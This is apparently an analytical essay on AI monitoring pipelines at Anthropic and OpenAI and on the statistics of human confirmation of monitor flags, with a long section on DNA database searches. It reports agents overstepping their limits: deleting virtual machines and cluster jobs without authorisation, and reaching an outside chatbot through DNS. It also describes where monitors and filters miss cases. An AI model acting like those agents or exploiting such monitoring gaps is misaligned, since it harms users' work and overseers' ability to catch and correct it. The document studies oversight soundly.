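# Is a human's confirmation of a monitor's flag independent evidence of AI misbehaviour?

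## What would make a human's confirmation independent of the flag?

AI companies now run many of their systems as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer (writing code, moving files, calling other programs) with little step-by-step supervision. The agents produce far more activity than people can read, so other AI systems read it first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, describes automated checks on all use of that model that involves tools, and an in-house version that pages people who can stop the work. People then examine a small part of what the automated readers mark as suspicious. When a person agrees that something went wrong, that agreement may be a second piece of evidence, or it may partly repeat what the machine had already contributed.

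In a case from mid-2026, a user inside OpenAI authorised an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected. This account comes from OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models, which includes a summary by the automated system that caught the episode. If an employee then reads the case and concludes that the agent misbehaved, how much more confident should we be than before the employee looked?

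A transcript is the stored record of one AI episode: the instructions, the visible reasoning, the actions and their results. A monitor is an automated system, usually an AI model itself, that reads transcripts and marks suspicious ones with a flag. The employee in the example is a reviewer, and a confirmation is a reviewer's judgement that a flagged episode was misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, but it does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

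Misbehaviour also needs a definition that does not depend on what the reviewer decides, since otherwise the reviewer could never be wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, has so far collected 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. OpenAI's monitor grades severity from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. These definitions still leave hard cases. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux wrote that, most commonly, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, and had then deleted the real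 home folder by an "honest mistake". The user loses the files either way, but a reviewer has to decide whether the agent knowingly overstepped or blundered, and two careful people could read the same deletion differently. The arithmetic below treats every episode as either bad or innocent, with no borderline cases.

Four quantities do the rest of the work:

- The base rate is the share of all episodes that are misbehaviour, before any flag or review.
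- The hit rate is the share of bad episodes that a monitor or reviewer calls bad.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent episodes that a monitor or reviewer calls bad.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the episode was bad than if it was innocent. For a flag or a confirmation, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Medical statisticians call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". Much of the relevant theory comes from their field, because doctors often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to learn who has it.

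### Independence once the truth is fixed

Write M for misbehaviour, F for a flag and H for a confirmation by the human reviewer. The confirmation is conditionally independent of the flag if two equations hold:

P(H | M, F) = P(H | M)

P(H | not M, F) = P(H | not M)

The vertical bar reads "given". The reviewer therefore says "bad" as often for flagged bad episodes as for bad episodes in general, and as often for flagged innocent episodes as for innocent episodes in general. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of five tests for a bacterial infection, states the assumption for a single patient: the second test is equally likely to come out positive whatever the result of the first. *Prevalence of respiratory disease in Irish preweaned dairy calves*, which deals with ultrasound and clinical scoring, says that under independence the true state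 of the animal accounts for the whole association between the two results.

A pair of judges can satisfy one equation and fail the other. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) therefore uses one parameter for the dependence between two tests among the diseased and another among the disease-free. In AI monitoring, the equation for innocent episodes is the more worrying one. Seeing a flag can raise a reviewer's hit rate from 90% to at most 100%, which hardly matters, but it can raise a false-alarm rate of 5% much further, and each increase makes a confirmation weaker evidence.

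Flags and confirmations should still agree often across all episodes if the monitor and the reviewer are both accurate. Imagine an artificial test set in which half the episodes are bad. The monitor has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the reviewer has 90% and 5%, and the reviewer judges every episode without any influence from the monitor. The reviewer will call bad about 89% of the episodes that the monitor flagged and about 13% of those it didn't. This gap arises because almost all the flagged episodes are bad, most of the others are innocent, and the reviewer can usually tell the difference. Both equations still hold exactly. Among the innocent episodes, for example, the reviewer errs 5% of the time whether or not the monitor flagged them.

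Agreement between two judges suggests dependence only when it exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures this excess by taking the share of healthy animals that test negative on both of two tests and subtracting the product of the tests' specificities. If the result is positive, the tests agree for some reason other than the animals' health. In the melioidosis study, a model that assumed independence predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 69 did. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the model were right (Bayesian p = 0.015).

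However, examining only the innocent episodes requires knowing which episodes are innocent. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can directly observe the correlation between two tests given the true state, because nobody observes the true state. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that when two tests err together, using one as the answer key can make the other look more accurate than it is. A company that grades its monitor by its reviewers' verdicts could therefore overestimate the monitor's accuracy if the monitor and reviewers err together.

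Statisticians do not expect full independence to be common either. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) calls it "arguably very unrealistic" for the five tests in its simulations and keeps it as a baseline. Full independence can also be a baseline for assessing a human's confirmation of a flag.

### The baseline in odds

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 episodes is bad and that, as before, the monitor flags 90% of bad episodes and 1% of innocent ones, while the reviewer confirms 90% of bad episodes and 5% of innocent ones. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that the episode was bad divided by the chance that it was innocent, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. That ratio is 90% ÷ 1% = 90 for a flag and 90% ÷ 5% = 18 for a confirmation.

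| Stage | Multiply odds by | Odds of misbehaviour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flag | – | 1 : 9,999 | 0.01% |
| After the flag | 90 | 90 : 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| After an independent confirmation | 18 | 1,620 : 9,999 | about 14% |

Counting episodes gives the same answer. Of a million episodes, 100 are bad and 999,900 are innocent. The monitor flags 90 of the bad episodes and 9,999 of the innocent ones. If reviewers checked every flag, they would confirm 81 of the bad episodes and about 500 of the innocent ones, so only 14% of the confirmed episodes (81 of 581) would be bad.

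Many people find that number shockingly low when a decent monitor and a decent reviewer agree. It is low because of the base rate: there are so many innocent episodes that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. Security engineers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for network intrusion detection systems. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that the field was still committing the fallacy and had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

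A high hit rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are right, either. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector meant to catch the moment when an agent recruited by someone else leaks information. It caught 82% of the leaking calls (31 of 38) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. That 24% may not hold outside the test. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains, the share of flags that are right depends on how common misuse is, and benchmark builders set that frequency far above anything in real use. In deployment, most flagged episodes are harmless.

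The human's confirmation multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 18, and most of the benefit comes from clearing innocent episodes. If the two judges are independent, their false-alarm rates multiply, so only 1% × 5% = 0.05% of innocent episodes are both flagged and confirmed. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, analysed the same arrangement for COVID-19, with a rapid test first and a laboratory test only for people who tested positive. In a simulated population of 100,000 with 20,000 infected, adding the laboratory test cut false positives from 2,400 to 48 but raised missed infections from 6,000 to 7,400. The main results depend on the two tests being independent.

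The confirmation's factor of 18 also depends on that independence assumption. The 5% in its denominator must be the reviewer's error rate on innocent episodes that the monitor flagged, and independence lets us use the error rate for innocent episodes in general. At the other extreme, a reviewer who endorsed every flag would contribute a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probability at 0.9%.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, draws on Anthropic's disclosures to report that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 a week. The imaginary monitor above flags about ten in every thousand, five to ten times as many. If nearly all transcripts are innocent, a monitor that flags at most two in a thousand cannot have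 a false-alarm rate much above 0.2%. With that rate, and everything else as before, the probability of misbehaviour is about 4% after the flag and 45% after an independent confirmation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the figures are about 8% and 62%. The 14% is therefore not an estimate for any particular company, and the base rate and hit rates are still guesses. The multiplication by 18 carries over to the other cases, but only if the reviewer's judgement is independent.

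### Four things that are easy to confuse

People who doubt the value of a confirmation may have any of four different facts in mind:

- A monitor searched through a vast number of episodes and picked this one out.
- The monitor and the reviewer read the same material.
- The reviewer knows that the monitor flagged the episode.
- Nobody checks the episodes that the monitor did not flag.

Only the shared material and the reviewer's knowledge of the flag threaten conditional independence directly.

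The monitor's search does not itself make the reviewer's confirmation less independent, because the equations already include the flag, F. If they hold, the reviewer's likelihood ratio is the same for a flagged episode as for any other. The rarity of misbehaviour among the searched episodes matters a great deal, but it enters the calculation through the base rate. Leaving unflagged episodes unchecked hides whatever the monitor missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that accuracy estimates are generally biased if they ignore that some cases never got the second test, which is known as verification bias. This is a problem for measuring the accuracy of the monitor or the reviewer, but it does not alter how the reviewer judges a flagged episode.

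Shared material is a more serious problem, and it can undermine independence even if the reviewer doesn't know about the flag. Medical tests have a very similar problem. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) lists two reasons why tests may agree on sick patients more often than independent tests would. They may have a similar biological basis, or both may detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, both the monitor and the reviewer will find a blatant deletion easier to detect than a quiet one. (Tests can also agree less often than independent tests would, if each is good at finding a different group of patients.) For healthy people, the simulation study of five tests gives depression as an example. People who fall short of the diagnosis may still be somewhat depressed, so different tests tend to be wrong about the same people.

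The virtual machine case illustrates how this could happen with an AI agent. Suppose that, contrary to the published account, the user had told the agent to clear machines 5, 6 and 7 in a message missing from the transcript. The monitor would wrongly flag the deletion as unauthorised. A reviewer who read the same transcript would repeat the mistake, even if they were honest and the flag hadn't influenced them.

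Knowing about the flag affects the reviewer's judgment but doesn't change the record. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open the findings, read the full explanation, and then compare it with what they intended and what the agent did. Users who follow these steps read the case for misbehaviour before they look at the actions. But they also know what they wanted, which the monitor could only infer, so their confirmation can add new evidence even if the flag influenced it. A company reviewer who has only the transcript and the monitor's summary lacks that advantage.

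## How do flagged episodes reach human reviewers at AI companies?

Before a reviewer at an AI company sees an episode, other AI systems have usually selected it, compared it with known false alarms and summarised it. The agent has also finished acting, which is why *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this offline monitoring. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about how they do this. Research protocols for controlling AI agents often include a reviewer too. In one protocol simulated in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), flagged cases go to a reviewer who can handle only a limited number.

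### Anthropic's pipeline

Suppose something like the virtual machine deletion had happened inside Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, explains how it might have reached a human reviewer. The agent would probably have been running in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models edit files and run commands. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 runs on at least 10% of these edits and commands. Each time, it reads all the agent's actions in the episode, so it could detect the deletion even if it ran only on a later command. The monitor produces about 10,000 flags a week. A long episode may draw several flags, so there may be fewer flagged episodes than flags.

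A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removes flags that have common innocent explanations. For example, if agents often delete temporary folders they created themselves and the monitor keeps flagging this, Sonnet 4.5 can discard those cases. A tool that also runs on Sonnet 4.5 then summarises the remaining transcripts and condenses the summaries further. Finally, a researcher in AI control, the field that looks for ways to keep AI agents in check even if they have bad aims, reads the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

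So the deletion could reach the researcher as a full transcript or only as a few AI-written sentences. Twenty transcripts for every 10,000 flags is one in 500. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags pass the filter or how the researcher chooses the 20.

By April, when Anthropic published a risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the pipeline had grown to two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompts the agent received, and it covers a sample of the traffic plus everything the first monitor flagged. This can correct some mistakes. In the virtual machine case, only the second monitor would directly read the user's message naming machines 1, 2 and 3, so it could better judge what the user had allowed.

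A further stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags and sends a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Across the whole pipeline, researchers review about 50 transcripts a week by hand and escalate them as needed. A security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a similar design, with a newer model in the second monitor and still about 50 transcripts reviewed a week.

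The number of flags has meanwhile risen much faster than the number of reviews. Pistillo and colleagues report 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, which means that a person reviews about one in 2,000, compared with one flag in 500 in February. The comparison is rough because the February figure is for flags rather than transcripts, and Anthropic had changed what it monitors by the time of the later figure. If some transcripts drew several flags in February, people read more than one in 500 flagged transcripts then, and the share has fallen more steeply since. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 million transcripts a week pass through Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so people review at most one in a million. The reviews almost always take place within a week.

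### Episodes that never enter the pipeline

An episode can also escape review because no monitor reads it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring left out traffic from outside Claude Code and missed the calls made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. The paper also reports that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's internal models caused a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

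*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that staff discovered without a monitor's flag. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started subagents that no monitor covered. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which alerted staff. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The investigators couldn't have been repeating a flag, but they also had much less evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

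### OpenAI's reviewers and its customers

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' transcripts for review. That is at least ten times the share that people review at Anthropic. But the figures come from different months and platforms, and a company could raise its share by escalating more false alarms.

OpenAI's process is also quick. Its monitor reportedly reads a full conversation within 30 minutes of the conversation ending. The person who receives an alert should then, within another 30 minutes, dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent. In one case from September 2026, an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half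 hours. Speed is desirable when an agent may still be doing damage, but a reviewer who starts three minutes after an alert has almost certainly started from the alert, and has little time to form a separate view of the episode before acting.

Outside developers who build on OpenAI's models receive less information. According to OpenAI's guide for them, an alert includes at most a broad category, "not a transcript or full investigation report", and sometimes no reason. OpenAI also cautions in the guide that a flag does not prove misbehaviour. Developers have to find the affected work in their own records and compare the agent's actions with what they wanted.

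A developer who knows only the category of concern must work out from the records what happened. This is inconvenient, but it may make the developer's confirmation more independent, because there is no detailed argument to repeat. A company reviewer who starts with a model-written summary knows more about where to look, but has also seen the model's assessment of what was wrong.

### What the companies have tested

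Most published tests cover the first stage of the pipeline. The table combines results from Anthropic's February and April documents with what Pistillo and colleagues quote from its August report.

| Stage | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor (February) | 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle misbehaviour | 91% flagged |
| | 37 simple synthetic transcripts from the UK's AI Security Institute | 100% flagged |
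| | 46 transcripts from scholars at Apollo Research | 98% flagged |
| | 5 real transcripts, edited by hand to include misbehaviour | 5 of 5 flagged |
| Filter and summaries (April) | 5 transcripts planted in a day's traffic | 4 of 5 surfaced |
| Summaries and human review (August) | No extensive evaluation | – |
| Follow-up investigations (February and April) | No evaluation | – |

The first four results are high hit rates, but people wrote, generated or edited all of these transcripts for testing, and real misbehaviour may be harder to recognise. The April update reports that Anthropic tried the second monitor on seven internal transcripts that it had selected for reckless behaviour or security risk. An early version flagged six and the current version flagged five, although the current version flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour in a separate test. Seven cases are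 too few for a reliable hit rate, but they are a reason not to assume that the 91% or the 100% carries over to real use.

We can learn even less about the filter from the planted transcripts. If the second stage missed half of such transcripts, it would still catch at least four in a set of five in about 19% of tests. Anthropic did not run a similar test on its other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changes the filters without checking how many real cases they then miss.

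The filter has dropped real cases. Twice, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later stages never brought them to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasises behaviour that could lead to the most serious harms, and says it would like such violations of the user's intent to surface. The virtual machine deletion is a similar accident, so the pipeline might have dropped it at the same point. However, the pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's deployment, as well as instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

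Even so, a filter like this could provide a lot of evidence. If it passes 80% of flagged bad episodes and 5% of flagged innocent ones, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 16, close to the human reviewer's 18 in the earlier example. In that example, the probability of misbehaviour after the flag was about 0.9%. It would rise to about 13% after the filter, and to about 72% after an independent human confirmation. The 80% comes from only five planted cases, so these numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for Anthropic. But they show that the probability of misbehaviour before human review depends heavily on the filter, so a calculation that skips the filter would leave out an important step.

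No comparable figure exists for the human reviewers. The August report, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, says that Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test in which a company planted flaws to see whether its human reviewers would catch them. Neither company therefore has measured rates to compare with the reviewer's 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example. GovAI recommends that companies report how many synthetic attacks their reviewers escalate. This would provide a hit rate, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the reviewers' false-alarm rate.

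OpenAI says its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported, though GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious cases. Because the employees reached their judgements without the monitor, this is still useful evidence about how well it works, but it doesn't measure how well people review its flags.

In the other check, described in Anthropic's April update, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings such as training and automated behavioural tests, where Claude models also act as monitors and scorers. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by searching for particular text, or by other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores. They didn't find many important cases that the models had missed. But they would have read only a tiny part of the traffic in that time, so they could easily have missed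 rare misbehaviour too.

### Where dependence can enter

Every automated stage in Anthropic's February pipeline used Claude models, as did the agents being monitored. Related models may misread a situation in the same way, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. For example, if a user authorises a deletion in an unusual phrase, the monitor may not recognise it as permission, and a filter built on a closely related model may make the same mistake. The episode would then reach the researcher after two judgements against it that rest on the same misunderstanding.

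The filter does more than repeat the monitor, since it discards 95% of the flags in the April version. But the innocent episodes that remain are the ones it failed to rule out. They probably look more suspicious than innocent episodes in general, and may look that way to people too. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation falls from 18 to 4.5, and the final probability in the example falls from 72% to about 39%, even if the reviewer has never seen the flag.

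AI-written summaries can mislead reviewers more directly. Anthropic uses its summarising tool to surface the most concerning actions, so the summaries may leave out harmless context. If the user in the virtual machine case had given permission halfway through a long conversation, a summary of the deletion might not mention it. A researcher who read only the summary could not discover that the flag was mistaken. Anthropic examined some of its monitors' written reasoning and believes that they generally report what they notice. That is reassuring about deliberate omissions, but a monitor could still leave out a permission that it overlooked.

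A researcher who reads the full transcript can find what the summary left out, so their confirmation should usually count for more than one based on the summary alone. They still know which action the summary singled out, though, and may spend most of their attention on it. A company that reports how many flags it has confirmed could make the number more informative by counting confirmations based on full transcripts separately from those based on summaries.

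Reviewers also know how episodes enter their queue, so if it contains only flagged episodes, hiding the monitor's explanation will not hide the flag. Reviewers might look harder for misbehaviour because an episode has been flagged. Or they might become careless after seeing many false alarms, which is how Anthropic explains its employees' low level of caution when they approve agents' commands one at a time. Careless reviewers who dismissed nearly everything would miss real cases, but their rare confirmations could be quite strong evidence.

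After the first review, a case may pass to other people. At Anthropic, someone reports the strange behaviour on the company's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. Anyone who joins at this stage will probably know that a colleague found the case serious, so their agreement may not be an independent judgement. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment, but says they may miss subtler forms where the evidence is ambiguous.

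Investigators have a large advantage over the first reviewer because they can look beyond the transcript. They can check the state of the machines, search for similar actions elsewhere, or ask the user what they had authorised. In the virtual machine case, a short conversation with the user would probably reveal more than rereading the transcript.

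## Does finding a suspect by searching a database weaken a DNA match?

A monitor picks each flagged episode out of an enormous number of others, and a search that wide will turn up some innocent episodes that look bad by chance. Statisticians and lawyers have argued since the 1990s over whether the same concern weakens DNA evidence when police find a suspect by searching a database. Most of the statisticians now think it doesn't, although they agree that the suspect may be much less likely to be guilty than the match suggests.

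### The Puckett case

In December 1972 someone raped and murdered Diana Sylvester in her San Francisco apartment. Police suspected Robert Baker, a street artist who had escaped from a mental institution, but they never charged him, and he died in 1978. According to Type Investigations' *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), police reopened the case in 2003 and found a DNA sample in the file.

A laboratory makes a DNA profile by measuring the length of the DNA at several places, called markers, where people differ. Many people share any one measurement, but very few share a long series of them. The random match probability is the chance that an unrelated person has the profile found at the scene. Type Investigations puts the chance that two people match on a full set of thirteen markers at often about one in a quadrillion.

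The Sylvester sample was much poorer. Clarke reports in *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* that it had only five and a half usable markers and was mixed with another person's DNA, presumably Sylvester's. An analyst added two and a half more markers from signals too faint to be conclusive, which gave just enough to search California's database of 338,000 profiles. The search matched John Puckett, who had committed two rapes and a sexual assault in the Bay Area in 1977. The match was a cold hit, meaning that nobody had previously suspected him.

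Apart from the match, the prosecution had only Puckett's record and his presence in the area when Sylvester died. None of the 28 sets of fingerprints from the scene were his. A prosecution expert put the random match probability at 1 in 1.1 million. Before the trial, Bicka Barlow, a DNA specialist in the public defender's office, argued that the court should multiply this by the size of the database, which gives 338,000 ÷ 1.1 million = 0.31, or about 1 in 3. The judge kept that figure from the jury, along with the evidence about Baker. The jurors asked in a note how Puckett had become a suspect, and the judge refused to answer. The jury convicted him in 2008. One juror, Joe Deluca, later said of the 1-in-3 figure, "Of course it would have changed things."

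Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The chance that one particular unrelated man would match is 1 in 1.1 million. If none of the 338,000 people in the database had left the sample, we should expect 0.31 chance matches among them. The chance of at least one such match is slightly lower, about 26%, because there could be more than one. The blog post *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)* illustrates this difference with a profile that one person in ten has and a database of ten people. Multiplying gives one expected match, but the chance of at least one is about 65%.

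Neither number is the probability that Puckett was innocent. Treating the random match probability as the chance that someone else left the DNA is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Treating 1 in 3 that way is also a mistake, and here it might have understated that chance.

### The argument for multiplying

Barlow's calculation came from the US National Research Council, which issued two reports on DNA evidence. In the first, published in 1992, the committee warned that a search "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses". If one person in 10,000 has a profile, a databank of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of containing a match by luck. The committee therefore wanted police to treat a database match only as a reason to test further markers, and wanted courts to hear only the results from those further markers.

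This rule wastes evidence, and a small or damaged sample may not have enough DNA for more tests. In 1996 a second committee let prosecutors use the original match but recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of people in the database. It used a coin analogy to explain why in *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of its National Academies report. If you toss 20 coins once each and all land heads, you have good reason to think they are biased, since fair coins would do this about once in a million attempts. But if you repeat the experiment often enough, 20 heads will eventually come up even with fair coins. The committee thought searching a database was like repeating the experiment.

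The Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr rejected this argument but defended the multiplication on other grounds. In 1999 he compared two hypotheses, that the source of the DNA is in the database and that the source is outside it. If the source is in the database, a search that produces one match is unsurprising. If not, the match must be a coincidence, and there were 338,000 chances for one. The likelihood ratio is 1.1 million ÷ 338,000, or about 3.25, which is weak evidence.

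Stockmarr objected to simply asking whether Puckett was the source, because nobody had any reason to ask about Puckett until the search produced his name. Statisticians have good reason to distrust hypotheses chosen after looking at the data. If a researcher tries a hundred useless drugs and writes up only the one that seemed to work, its apparent success is due to luck.

### What the match shows about one person

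Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, had already argued the opposite, that a search makes the DNA evidence slightly stronger. They imagined a database of everyone on earth and a laboratory that never errs. If exactly one person matches, that person must be the source. Yet someone who discounts the match by the size of the database would have to call it worthless, because a search of the whole world was bound to find a match.

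The general result can be derived in a few steps, which *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) sets out in detail. Suppose that N people could have left the sample and that, before any testing, each is equally likely to have done so. The database holds n of them, the random match probability is p, and the laboratory makes no errors. The search finds exactly one match. We then need the probability of that result given each possible source.

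- If the matching person is the source, they match for certain, and each of the other n − 1 people in the database fails to match with probability 1 − p. The result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
- If someone else in the database is the source, that person would have matched too. The result is impossible.
- If someone outside the database is the source, the matching person matches by coincidence and the other n − 1 still fail to match. The result has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

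There are N − n people outside the database. Bayes' theorem divides the probability for the matching person by the total for everyone, and the factor (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ cancels:

P(matching person is the source) = 1 / (1 + (N − n)p)

If police had tested only this person, n would be 1:

P(matching person is the source) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)p)

The probability is higher after a search because the search clears everyone else in the database, so only N − n other people might have left the sample, rather than N − 1.

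Suppose that 10 million people could have left the DNA in the Sylvester case, including everyone in the database. The search leaves 9,662,000 of them untested. If each has a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching by coincidence, we should expect about 8.8 matches among them. Puckett is then one of roughly 9.8 candidates, so the probability that he was the source is 10.2%. If police had tested only Puckett, it would be 9.9%, so the search slightly strengthens the case against him.

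The 10 million is an assumption, and both probabilities depend heavily on it:

| People who could be the source | Only Puckett tested | All 338,000 tested, only Puckett matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| 1 million | 52% | 62% |
| 500,000 | 69% | 87% |
| 338,000 (everyone is in the database) | 76% | 100% |

Biedermann and colleagues also give a simple example. Three people could have left a stain, so each starts with a 1 in 3 probability of having left it. A test clears one, which raises the probability for each of the other two to 1 in 2. One of those two then matches a profile that 1% of people have, which raises that person's probability to 99%.

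In reality, people are not all equally likely to be the source before the match. If Puckett's record and his presence in the area made him ten times as likely a source as the average person outside the database, the 10% would become 53%. If they made him a hundred times as likely, it would be 92%. Evidence about other people matters too. A juror who had heard about Baker, whose DNA police could no longer test, might have put the chance that Baker left the sample at 50% before the match. If the remaining 50% were spread evenly over the 10 million, the match would raise Puckett's probability to only about 5%. So the evidence about Baker was more useful to the jury than an adjustment to the DNA statistic.

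### Two hypotheses with the same answer

Both camps used likelihood ratios, as *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* points out, and still reached opposite conclusions. They disagreed because they were testing different hypotheses. With 10 million equally likely sources, the calculations look like this:

| | "Someone in the database is the source" | "Puckett is the source" |
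|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | about 1 : 29 | 1 : 9,999,999 |
| Likelihood ratio of the result | about 3.25 | about 1.14 million |
| Odds after the search | about 1 : 8.8 | about 1 : 8.8 |
| Probability after the search | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The answers have to agree because Puckett was the only person in the database who matched, so if the source is in the database, it is Puckett. The hypothesis that the source is in the database starts out far more probable than the hypothesis that Puckett is the source, but the evidence for it is weaker by almost exactly the amount needed to compensate. The 1.14 million is the ordinary ratio of 1.1 million divided by the chance, before the search, that the source was outside the database (96.6%). *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) derives this shortcut.

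Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, wrote that the 1996 committee had "given the right answer to the wrong question". A court tries one defendant and needs to know whether that person left the sample. Donnelly and Friedman also answered Stockmarr's worry about choosing the hypothesis after the search. Before the search, Puckett was a possible source, as were millions of others. His odds of being the source were extremely low but not zero, so the match could raise them.

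Those low starting odds give the protection that the multiplication was supposed to provide. Suppose witness evidence had already given Puckett an even chance of being the source. The match would then have raised the odds to 1.1 million to 1. After a cold hit with no other evidence, the same match raises them only to about 1 to 9. The DNA evidence is equally strong in both cases, and the odds differ only because of what else we know. Starting from 1 in 10 million and also cutting the likelihood ratio to 3.25 would count the absence of earlier suspicion twice, giving Puckett only about 1 chance in 3 million of being the source.

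Multiplying also gives strange results when people apply it to an individual. Balding and Donnelly imagined a defence lawyer who asks for more searches. If a second database of 338,000 people contained no match, Barlow's 1 in 3 would become 3 in 5 and the evidence would seem weaker, although the search had cleared another 338,000 people. The result of the formula above would instead rise from 10.2% to 10.6%. Donnelly and Friedman found that with a large enough database, a match could even count as evidence of innocence. If the database in the Puckett case had held 2 million people, the ratio would have been 1.1 million ÷ 2 million = 0.55, which is below 1, and Puckett could have claimed that matching the crime sample was evidence of his innocence.

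Donnelly and Friedman replied to the coin example with a different experiment. Someone drops a biased coin into a piggy bank full of coins that look the same. You take out a handful and toss each one 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the others land heads about half the time. If anything, the ordinary results from the others make you a little more confident that you have found the biased coin. This works because we know that the bank contains a biased coin, just as we know that somebody left the DNA.

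Statisticians have mostly settled the debate. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, wrote that the views of Stockmarr and the council conflicted with those of many statisticians in the field. Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, reported that most experts preferred the likelihood ratio to multiplying. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a guide for American judges, calls that preference the dominant view in the journals. Some experts still disagree, including a German commission that Biedermann and colleagues criticise for holding that a search should weaken the case against a suspect.

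A presentation abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2010) complained that US laboratories had ignored both of the council's reports and kept using the plain random match probability. In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled that this number remains relevant after a search, because the jury should know how rare the profile is. Kaye reports that the leading decisions agree, but generally also treat the multiplied number as admissible. *Searching DNA databases* (Oxford University Press, 2025) still describes the choice of statistic as contentious in court. A jury that hears only how rare the profile is, and isn't told that the suspect was found through a search, may assume that police had other reasons to suspect him, an issue Puckett's jurors asked about.

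### How often a cold hit points to the wrong person

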